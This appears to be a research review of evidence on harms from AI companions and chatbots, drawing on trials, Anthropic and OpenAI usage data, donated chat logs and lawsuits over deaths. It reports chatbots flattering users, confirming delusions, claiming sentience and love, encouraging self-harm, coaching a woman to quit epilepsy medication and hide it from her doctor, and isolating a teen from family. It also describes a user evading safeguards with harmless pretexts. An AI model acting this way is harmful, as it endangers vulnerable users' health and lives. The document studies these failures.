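In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addiction people can keep wanting what they no longer much like. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as showing this pattern, which they call a signal of dependency formation.

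They express the extra risk as a number needed to harm, meaning how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected. It is the inverse of the difference in risk:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_{\text{warm}} - p_{\text{cold}}} = 23 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{warm}} - p_{\text{cold}} \approx 4.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

For people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, the number was 11, or about 9 points. "Harm" is a strong word for this, because someone could fit the pattern by growing a little sadder at each ending and enjoying the chat a little less, without losing sleep or trying to stop. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, so they may just have been sorry that the study was over.

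Discussing emotional matters with the AI for a month left people in slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations kept people from benefiting from something else, rather than harming them directly. This second comparison is tentative, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation.

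More warmth didn't always mean more attachment, since a moderately warm version had the strongest effects and the warmest put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than that moderate version. They also warn that developers who train on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much people will keep enjoying a warm model, because its advantage is greatest at the start.

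### Telling compulsive use from heavy use

None of these trials could provide much evidence of compulsive use, because the researchers paid people to take part. Hours of use alone don't show that use is compulsive either.

Clinical-style questionnaires on compulsive use, many of them adapted from work on internet use, typically cover whether someone thinks about the product when away from it, uses it to escape low moods, has tried and failed to cut down, or has let work and friendships suffer. In a survey of companion users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no direct link between session length and loneliness, but the two were linked indirectly, partly through scores for problematic use. These scores were highest in two groups, labeled "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". People can therefore score high for problematic use even if they use a companion only moderately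 or seem satisfied.

The questionnaires may not fit chatbots well. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots with others who did not, and found that existing measures of AI dependence poorly matched participants' own accounts. The dependent group used chatbots more often, and the groups differed in how their use had changed over time, but session length did not differ significantly.

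People may also be dependent on different things. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) uses posts in online forums to distinguish escapist role-play, attachment to a companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which someone can't stop asking questions. Forum posts are useful for finding varied cases but can't show how common they are. The paper describes such cases as relatively rare and warns against treating everyday habits as illnesses.

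A court has already considered whether social media feeds are addictive, in the case that ended in a verdict against Meta and YouTube. Economists study the question by testing whether people will pay, or limit their own future choices, to use a product less. This approach is based on present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now.

Suppose that at eleven at night another hour with a companion is worth 6 units of pleasure to a woman, and that the lost sleep will cost her 9 units the next day. Let $b$ be the weight she gives to anything in the future compared with the present, and let it be 0.6. In the morning, the pleasure and the cost both lie ahead, so she discounts them equally and plans to stop at eleven:

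$$0.6 \times (6 - 9) = -1.8$$

At eleven the pleasure is immediate and she discounts only the cost, so she carries on:

$$6 - 0.6 \times 9 = 0.6$$

The next morning she regrets it and makes the same plan again. She would give up as much as 1.8 units for a lock that closed the app at eleven. Her use is compulsive, unlike that of her neighbour, who uses the app for the same hours. He gets 10 units of pleasure from the hour she regrets, loses just as much sleep and would give up nothing for the lock, because he still wants to stay up when he thinks about it in the morning.

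In an experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song temporarily paid people to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it had been partly a habit. Letting people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially, though someone like the neighbour would have had no reason to set a limit.

The experiment, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott and colleagues attribute about a third of the time people spend on social media to addiction. This estimate is based on an economic model of how people would behave without unforeseen habits or lapses of self-control.

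The test can miss people who don't know they have a problem. If the woman is sure each morning that tonight will be different, she won't pay for a lock, and Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their lack of self-control. A lock also has to be strict enough to work. According to *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on a tool of this kind, stricter tools generally cut screen time more, but the right level of strictness is hard to find.

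The chatbot trials didn't offer participants a way to lock themselves out. A companion-app experiment that offered one would be easy and safe to run, and it would provide far more evidence about compulsive use than another survey of hours spent.

### Relief, and what users can tell us about it

Many people say that AI companions help them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using an ordinary AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to account for the relief. In a six-week study the review cites, students given a wellness companion ended with better emotional and general well-being than students without one. This design can't separate the companion's effect from the effect of being given something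 that promises to help.

A trial at the University of British Columbia had a less favourable result. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students each texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only texting another student reduced loneliness, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. According to the review, the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The two sets of results needn't conflict, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a fortnight later.

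Kirk and colleagues found much the same with mood. People felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one. The benefit shrank over the month, and their emotional health at the end was no different.

Interviews can record individual experiences that averages leave out. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of people in romantic relationships with AI, thought the relationship had been good for them. One found it easier to keep taking her medication with her companion around, the opposite of the dangerous medication choices people worry about. Another used a companion for support between therapy sessions. A third couldn't tell whether the companion's answer was right or just welcome, but still thought the companion had helped a lot.

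Some users even credit a companion with easing thoughts of suicide, a benefit that Kirk and colleagues list among the claims in earlier research. These reports deserve to be taken seriously because a trial that withheld support from people in crisis would be unethical, and because someone who says a conversation got them through a night knows more about that night than a researcher does.

Users who say a companion kept them from suicide can't know what would have happened without it, and suicidal crises often pass. People who blame a companion for their troubles can't know this either. Surveys of users also miss those who died, and are unlikely to get answers from those who gave up the app in disgust. Self-reports are good evidence that companions comfort people and that some people value this highly. They are weak evidence that companions prevent suicide on balance, and no evidence that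 an app that comforts one user is safe for another.

Comfort also depends on whether people wanted to talk to an AI. In Shi and colleagues' short experiments, people chose whether to tell an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI above a human only if they had chosen the AI, though another model rated the AI no less empathetic towards those who had wanted a human. Surveys of people who have chosen an AI companion will therefore give more positive results than surveys of the rest of the population would.

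### Whether longer use is self-destructive

For most people, longer use of a chatbot is probably not self-destructive and probably does not lead to self-destructive actions. In trials lasting three or four weeks, people who talked with a chatbot every day ended up, on average, about as lonely as the comparison groups and in similar mental health. However, the daily sessions were short, and the trials could easily have missed serious harm to a few people.

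For a minority, longer use could cause harm by crowding out other people, as it might for the man. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This fits the shift in preferences that Shi and colleagues found. The route to harm is plausible but unproven, because people who are already withdrawing from others may also turn to a companion.

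Longer use is self-destructive in itself only when it is compulsive and does serious harm, as it would if the woman lost sleep every night for a year and then lost her job. Some people probably use companions this way, since weak self-control is common with social media. But researchers haven't yet measured how many people do, or how much it harms them.

Compulsive use passes the test of mechanism more easily than the man's case does because it can result from present bias and habit. But a warm companion that people grow attached to may also become better at persuading them, since Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance includes acting on the AI's advice. The woman's case also shows how harm could occur without a persuader, since it doesn't require anyone to send her a manipulative goodbye. There are real people like her among social media users, but the trials don't document one whom a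 companion has seriously harmed.

The clearest difference is in the remedies. A ban on manipulation would cover the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected, but it wouldn't help the woman go to bed. She needs a lock she can set in the morning and can't easily undo at night. A lock wouldn't help the man, who doesn't want to stop. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* notes that current legislation on companion chatbots focuses on long sessions, which did not distinguish dependent users from the rest.

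## Conversation records from deployed assistants

Conversation records from deployed assistants include people in crisis, whom trials mostly leave out. These people chose to use the assistant and typed whatever they wanted. Outside researchers rarely see these records, so most of the evidence comes from the companies that make the assistants.

### What Anthropic measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. They were not looking for self-harm in particular. They wanted to know how often a conversation might disempower someone, which on their definition can happen in three ways, illustrated here with the man from the opening case:

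- The person's beliefs become less accurate. The man comes to think that his family would be better off without him.
- The person's value judgments drift from the values they hold. The man begins to measure his worth by his salary, although he has never judged anyone else that way.
- The person's actions stop matching their values. The man sends his brother a cold message that the chatbot wrote, although he wants to keep the friendship.

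This definition excludes mere changes in behaviour. Nearly all technology changes what people do, usually by design, and sometimes people lose skills without losing anything they care about. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but still gets where they want to go. Sharma and colleagues count deference only when it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions at odds with their own values. If deference were harmful in itself, taking good advice would be a harm, as would a child's deference to a parent or an adult's choice to let another person decide things for them.

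A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the likelihood that a conversation distorts beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor uses it well. A conversation with severe potential therefore did not necessarily harm anyone.

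The smaller of two Claude models discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three measures. Other software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages. In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate conversation as severe still counts as a match.

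### How often it happened

Anthropic published the following approximate rates.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability of the user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

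The severe rates have received the most attention, but they might not include the man's conversation. For beliefs, a conversation counts as severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information. It counts as moderate if the assistant validates a questionable belief or fails to challenge a misperception, which fairly describes the reply he got.

Vulnerability describes the user's situation, such as an acute crisis, rather than Claude's behavior. Sharma and colleagues call it an amplifying factor, along with attachment to the assistant, reliance on it, and treating it as an authority. Conversations had disempowerment potential more often when these factors were more severe. Perhaps Claude responds worse to people in distress, or perhaps they ask for the judgments that are easiest to get wrong.

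About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and wellness. The rate was under 1 per cent for software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of Claude's use. A companion app, where almost every conversation is personal, could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if its model behaved as Claude does.

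Claude most often distorted beliefs through sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. It rarely did so by making things up. The distortions most often concerned what other people think or feel, as with the man's belief about his family. Users usually asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, so the distortion tended to grow during the conversation. In one group of severe cases, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that ordinary technical glitches were proof of it.

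Cases of distorted value judgments and actions followed a steadier pattern. Users repeatedly asked whether a partner's behaviour was abusive or what they should write back, and Claude gave a verdict or a complete script. Anthropic stresses that these users were not passively manipulated, because they voluntarily handed over their judgment and Claude went along with it. As the developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing the cases this way. Its description also fits the philosophical comparison of an AI companion to a host who doesn't stop a drunken guest from driving home, and such a host is still to blame even if the guest asked for his keys.

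### Signs of actual harm

In some conversations, users wrote that they had acted on a false belief or that they regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. Sharma and colleagues treat such remarks as evidence that the potential was realized. They found remarks about beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and about actions in 0.018 per cent (about 1 in 5,600). They found none about value judgments.

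One group of about 50 conversations involved people who had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once and said the words had not been their own. In another group of similar size, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most kept their beliefs. Regret is a poor sign of false beliefs, since people have to see a mistake before they can regret it.

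The researchers think their figures are probably lower bounds, because people who come to regret a decision seldom return to the same conversation to say so. That is likely, but other errors could inflate the figures. The model may have misread some remarks, and some of these people would have sent an angry message or believed in a conspiracy anyway.

### The rise over time and users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual disempowerment rose that summer and then fell.

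The rate rose partly because people were discussing more personal subjects, but it also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. People may have become more willing to confide in an assistant. The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so troubling personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stays the same.

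Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation on all three measures. Approval fell below average once users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own, but it stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore see low approval when users regretted messages they had sent, but high approval when the assistant had confirmed a delusion. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them.

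Because approval can shape training, the researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They picked the 360 conversations most likely to draw out a disempowering reply from a set of 3,600 invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers checked which replies the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set did not much change how likely it was to be disempowering.

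So this preference model did not favor the kinds of replies that users rated highly, but it did little to discourage them either. The test is rough because the prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, and the model that graded the replies sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "you know best".

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users, rather than conversations, that show signs of trouble each week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

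| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the numbers of people can't be added together. The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, 2026) give a later figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. At the same rates, that would mean 630,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.35 million in each of the other groups.

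OpenAI warns that such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide. A detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or 999 people. It flags 1,799 users in total, more than half of them by mistake, so the estimated rate is 80 per cent too high. A detector that missed more people and raised fewer false alarms could make the estimate too low.

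Even exact figures on what people bring to ChatGPT would not show how it affects them. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will be suicidal whatever the product is like. There are also no earlier figures to compare these with. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when the disturbing conversations began, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations and did not yet search for signs of self-harm or distress.

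OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent both in difficult conversations about mental health and in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent where users were emotionally reliant. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies on self-harm and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. These reductions are relative, so a 65 per cent cut could take the failure rate from 10 per cent to 3.5 or from 1 per cent to 0.35. The difference is large for more than a million people a week.

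OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a newer measure called safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can consider in a later conversation. In internal tests on suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updates increased safe replies by 50 per cent in long conversations. Across separate conversations, the increase was 39 per cent with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Such notes could help someone who comes back every night for three weeks, as the man did. But OpenAI reserves them for rare, high-risk situations, and he never mentioned suicide.

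The company has also looked for failures it had not defined in advance. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, the user grew more anxious while ChatGPT helped with a plan to make a girl cry. The method can find problems that users don't notice, but it works only when their mood visibly drops. It would miss the man, who sounded grateful, and so would a search for bad ratings.

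### Turning a rate into a number of people

Anthropic's rates are shares of conversations, so converting them into people takes more assumptions than OpenAI's do. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 of those would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. These are still numbers of conversations. The number of people in a week is

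$$\text{people} = \frac{N \times p \times g}{k}$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations that week, $p$ is the share that the classifier flags, $g$ is the share of flags that are correct, and $k$ is the average number of correctly flagged conversations per affected person. With 700 million conversations a week and a rate of 0.076 per cent, the classifier flags 532,000. The rest depends on $g$ and $k$, which the study did not measure.

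| Flagged conversations per affected person | If every flag is correct | If half the flags are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 532,000 people | 266,000 people |
| 7 (one every night) | 76,000 people | 38,000 people |

The same published rate thus gives estimates from 38,000 to 532,000. The choice of $k$ changes the estimate most, because the study's data cover each conversation separately, so seven people with one bad conversation each are counted the same as one person with seven. The people who worry clinicians most may well be the ones who come back every night. If so, fewer people are affected than it first appears, but each is exposed much more.

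The 100 million is a round number for an imaginary chatbot, and applying Claude's rate to it assumes that the chatbot's users discuss the same things as Claude's users and get similar replies. A yearly total also depends on whether the same people are affected each week. If the same 76,000 people are affected every week, the total is 76,000, but if they are different people each week, it is almost 4 million. None of these totals is a count of people harmed, because the rate measures only the potential for harm.

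### Inside delusional spirals

Researchers need users to donate their whole chat histories to see what happens to one person over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, draws on logs from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Many participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report such harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, although the researchers could not identify the model for nine participants.

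After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes for message content, such as a delusional claim by the user or a claim by the chatbot to be conscious. A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 judgments, it matched the human raters' majority judgment 78 per cent of the time. Because suicidal messages are sensitive, two researchers read all 81 that the model had flagged and confirmed 69. They could not correct for suicidal messages the model had missed, and people often talk about suicide indirectly.

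More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained at least one form of sycophancy. (Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as more than 80 per cent.) In about 37 per cent of messages, the chatbot said that the user or their ideas had great significance. Chatbots also dismissed evidence against a user's theory. Nine of the logs featured pseudoscientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel.

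These percentages are hard to interpret because the study had no logs from ordinary users to compare them with. One of the codes for sycophancy covers summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners often do. Moore and colleagues also left out logs without signs of delusion, so the finding that every participant showed such signs follows from how they chose the logs. They say that their codes describe these conversations and can't be used to identify delusional ones.

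The chatbots' claims about themselves are more distinctive. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot said or implied that it had feelings or was conscious, and 21 per cent of all chatbot messages did this. At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and when they did, it became much more likely to express romantic interest in return and to present itself as sentient within its next few messages. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Voinea and colleagues' comparison with make-believe fits this case only up to the point where the person formed that belief.

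Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They went on for at least 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such claims may keep people talking, as the apps' replies to goodbyes do. But someone falling in love with a chatbot would both say so and stay longer, and the researchers could adjust only for how far into the conversation the message came.

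When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66 per cent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent. In about 10 per cent they encouraged or assisted self-harm, which goes well beyond agreeing too readily. These percentages are based on a small number of cases, and most of the chats predate the later safety updates, but the replies went to real people, one of whom later died by suicide.

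### What happened outside the conversation

A log ends when the user stops typing. It looks the same whether he then rang his brother or hurt himself, so researchers have to ask people what happened next.

Morrin and colleagues examined 185 reports gathered by the Human Line Project, about half from users and half from people close to them. The project also supplied many of the Stanford study's logs, so some of the same people may appear in both. Clinicians who coded the reports found delusional beliefs in 102 of them. Across all 185, 57 per cent described social isolation, 33 per cent the breakdown of a relationship and 17 per cent the loss of a job. Thirteen per cent described compulsive use of the chatbot, and four reports, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. Only eight reports mentioned recovery.

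Nobody verified these accounts, and they come from people who already blamed a chatbot. The share reporting isolation differed by 54 percentage points between users' own accounts and those written by others, so the results depend heavily on who is reporting. Only about half of the accounts involving delusions mention a chatbot validating the delusion, far fewer than the logs would suggest, but a short account written months later can easily leave that out.

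Most people who gave a date said the trouble began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats. Morrin and colleagues mention both, but also point out that more people were using chatbots by then. The rise in Anthropic's data began at about the same time, in a product the GPT-4o update didn't affect, which is a reason not to blame everything on that update.

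Researchers also cannot tell from a log what would have happened without the chatbot. The man might have rung his brother on those evenings, or he might have lain awake alone and felt worse. About a third of the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, while in 45 per cent the chatbot use seemed to coincide with a new illness. Some of those illnesses would have begun anyway, and becoming unwell may lead a person to talk to a chatbot more. Companies could get closer to an answer by comparing later signs of crisis among users who happened to receive a model update early with those among similar users who received it late. They would still see only the people who kept using the product.

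### Endorsement and delegation

The records support persuasion as the mechanism more than one might expect. Claude rarely argued people into false beliefs, but users treated its agreement as independent confirmation, and some told it that it had opened their eyes. This fits the argument that a companion's agreement can persuade people as a friend's would.

By contrast, the people who sent the regretted messages did not come to believe anything new. They let Claude decide what to say, and afterwards did not recognise themselves in it. Delegating in this way can do damage without persuading anyone, which supports the view that harm and persuasion are separable. But most of the damage was to relationships, which falls outside the self-destructive conduct at issue here. The donated logs do concern grave harm, but they are full of flattery and declarations of love, so they aren't a clear case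 of harm without persuasion.

The remedies differ mainly in what a safeguard has to examine. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mostly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. A filter for manipulative messages would have the same weakness, because much of the pattern in these records lies in the user's repeated requests. Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming sentience or professing love, which a rule against deception might already require. They also doubt that giving out a helpline number is enough, since many of their participants had repeated crises while they kept chatting.

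## Case reports of deaths and injuries

Lawsuits and inquests can show what happened to a person after their last message to a chatbot. Relatives and doctors describe what they saw, and sometimes there are laboratory results. But most of the detail comes from families who are suing or companies defending themselves, and each side chooses what to quote. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's survey of court dockets, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The claims below about chatbots and deaths are therefore mostly allegations, though reporters have seen the conversations in two cases.

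These cases involve five kinds of conduct by AI systems: supplying information, agreeing with the user, discouraging outside help, urging the user to act, and building a false picture of reality. Most cases involve several of these.

### Deaths after immersion in a story

A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in March 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a character on the companion app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and the character reportedly encouraged his belief that AI would save the planet if he gave up his life. It once asked him why he had not died sooner if he wanted to die. His widow, who shared the chat logs with the press, said that he would still be alive without the chatbot.

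Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was making the model safer, partly by adding a helpful message when users raised dangerous subjects. A co-founder told Vice that Chai itself had optimised the underlying model to be more emotional, fun and engaging. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company wanted a user to die. The case resembles the invented case of the man and his companion in that respect, but Chai's character went beyond sympathy when it asked about the delay.

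Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother alleged in her lawsuit that he had become intensely attached to a fictional character on Character.AI and withdrawn from other people. In chat excerpts that newspapers published, the character objected when he wrote openly about suicide. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to it, and it encouraged him to come.

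Anyone who knows what happened next reads that exchange as being about death, but the model may simply have continued a story in which a character welcomes somebody home. If so, it urged the boy towards an act that nothing in its output described as dangerous. His meaning was clear only from what he had said on other days.

The defendants relied mainly on legal arguments. According to Moen, they argued that free speech rights barred the claims and that the app was not a product, and Google, which the family also sued, said it had neither made nor distributed the app. The family dropped the case in October 2026 after a settlement. The company filed for bankruptcy the same month (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). No court decided whether the conversations contributed to his death.

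Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide in October 2025. His father alleges that Google's Gemini convinced Gavalas that he was on a covert mission to free a sentient AI and that federal agents were pursuing him. The father also alleges that this belief first led his son to attempt an attack near Miami International Airport. The law firm Edelson lists the father's suit among several such cases in which it represents families.

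Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Even if it did, this may have done little good. According to his father, he believed the AI was conscious and needed rescuing, so a reminder that he was talking to an AI did not contradict that belief. To be useful, a reply would have had to tell him that the mission was not real.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

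Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to end his life (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They say it first encouraged him to think positively, then began supplying information about suicide methods in January 2025.

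His parents also allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people close to him, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. According to their complaint, it told him that his brother had met only the version of him that he chose to show. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning and step in, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave the sign out and offered its conversation with him as the place where someone would see him.

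In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chat history showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company quoted his statement that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT. It also said he had looked for information elsewhere, had got past safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and had told ChatGPT that people he turned to had ignored him.

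The family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Neither this count nor the count of referrals to help means much alone, because a reply that tells someone to call a crisis line usually adds to both. A hundred referrals to strangers also wouldn't make up for one message that succeeded in steering him away from his family.

This allegation is also hard to explain as sycophancy. According to his parents, Adam had said he wanted somebody to stop him, so an assistant that merely agreed with him would have encouraged him to let someone do so. One could read the reply as a clumsy attempt to make him put something dangerous away, but it still left him with fewer people who knew he was at risk.

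### Bowen Wan and her epilepsy medication

Bowen Wan's conversations with ChatGPT are the best documented of these cases because New York Times reporters had access to all of them. She and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages, according to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026). Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. Several drugs failed before one controlled her seizures, but that drug sometimes made it hard for her to find words. Amazon laid her off in late 2025, and as an immigrant from China she needed another job within months to have a chance of staying in the country. She was afraid that her speech would hurt her chances in interviews.

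In January 2026 she began asking ChatGPT about lowering her dose. It sometimes told her to talk to her doctor. But her parents allege that it wrote a 25-day schedule for stopping the drug and repeatedly encouraged her to keep to it when she had doubts. Before an appointment with her doctor, it allegedly advised her not to mention the plan. When she turned down a blood test that would have shown the drug level falling, it praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". By 10 February she had stopped completely and was reporting fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures. ChatGPT told her this was only withdrawal. She died about two days later.

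Wan had asked for similar help before. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she asked ChatGPT whether the two of them could cut her antidepressant pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT said she absolutely could. It called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and said that some doctors tacitly allowed it, especially for patients as "highly cognitively sensitive" as she was. Several medical professionals told the New York Times that they had never heard the term. On a bad day during the later taper, ChatGPT told her that she "must persevere".

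OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT that it had since withdrawn. The company retired that model, GPT-4o, the day before Wan's body was found. In the statements reported so far, it has not disputed what the messages contained.

The physical evidence is also stronger here than in the other chatbot cases. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports from the complaint that her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. According to the drug's label, stopping abruptly may bring on more seizures, and the dose should be reduced in stages over at least two weeks. ChatGPT's schedule was longer than that, so speed may not have been the main danger.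 Tapering as the label describes doesn't make it safe for someone who relies on the drug to control seizures to stop taking it unsupervised. Doctors considered what she did unsafe, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

Wan's case is useful because nobody can say that ChatGPT only reflected a wish to die. She did not die by suicide, and she very much wanted to get on with her life. She came to ChatGPT with a reasonable aim, to speak fluently in an interview, and a risky idea for achieving it. According to her parents, she asked about taking less and came away with a plan to take none.

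### Molly Russell and the feed

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017, before chatbots of this kind existed. The evidence at her 2022 inquest concerned what social media platforms had shown her. In her last six months, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which related to depression, self-harm or suicide.

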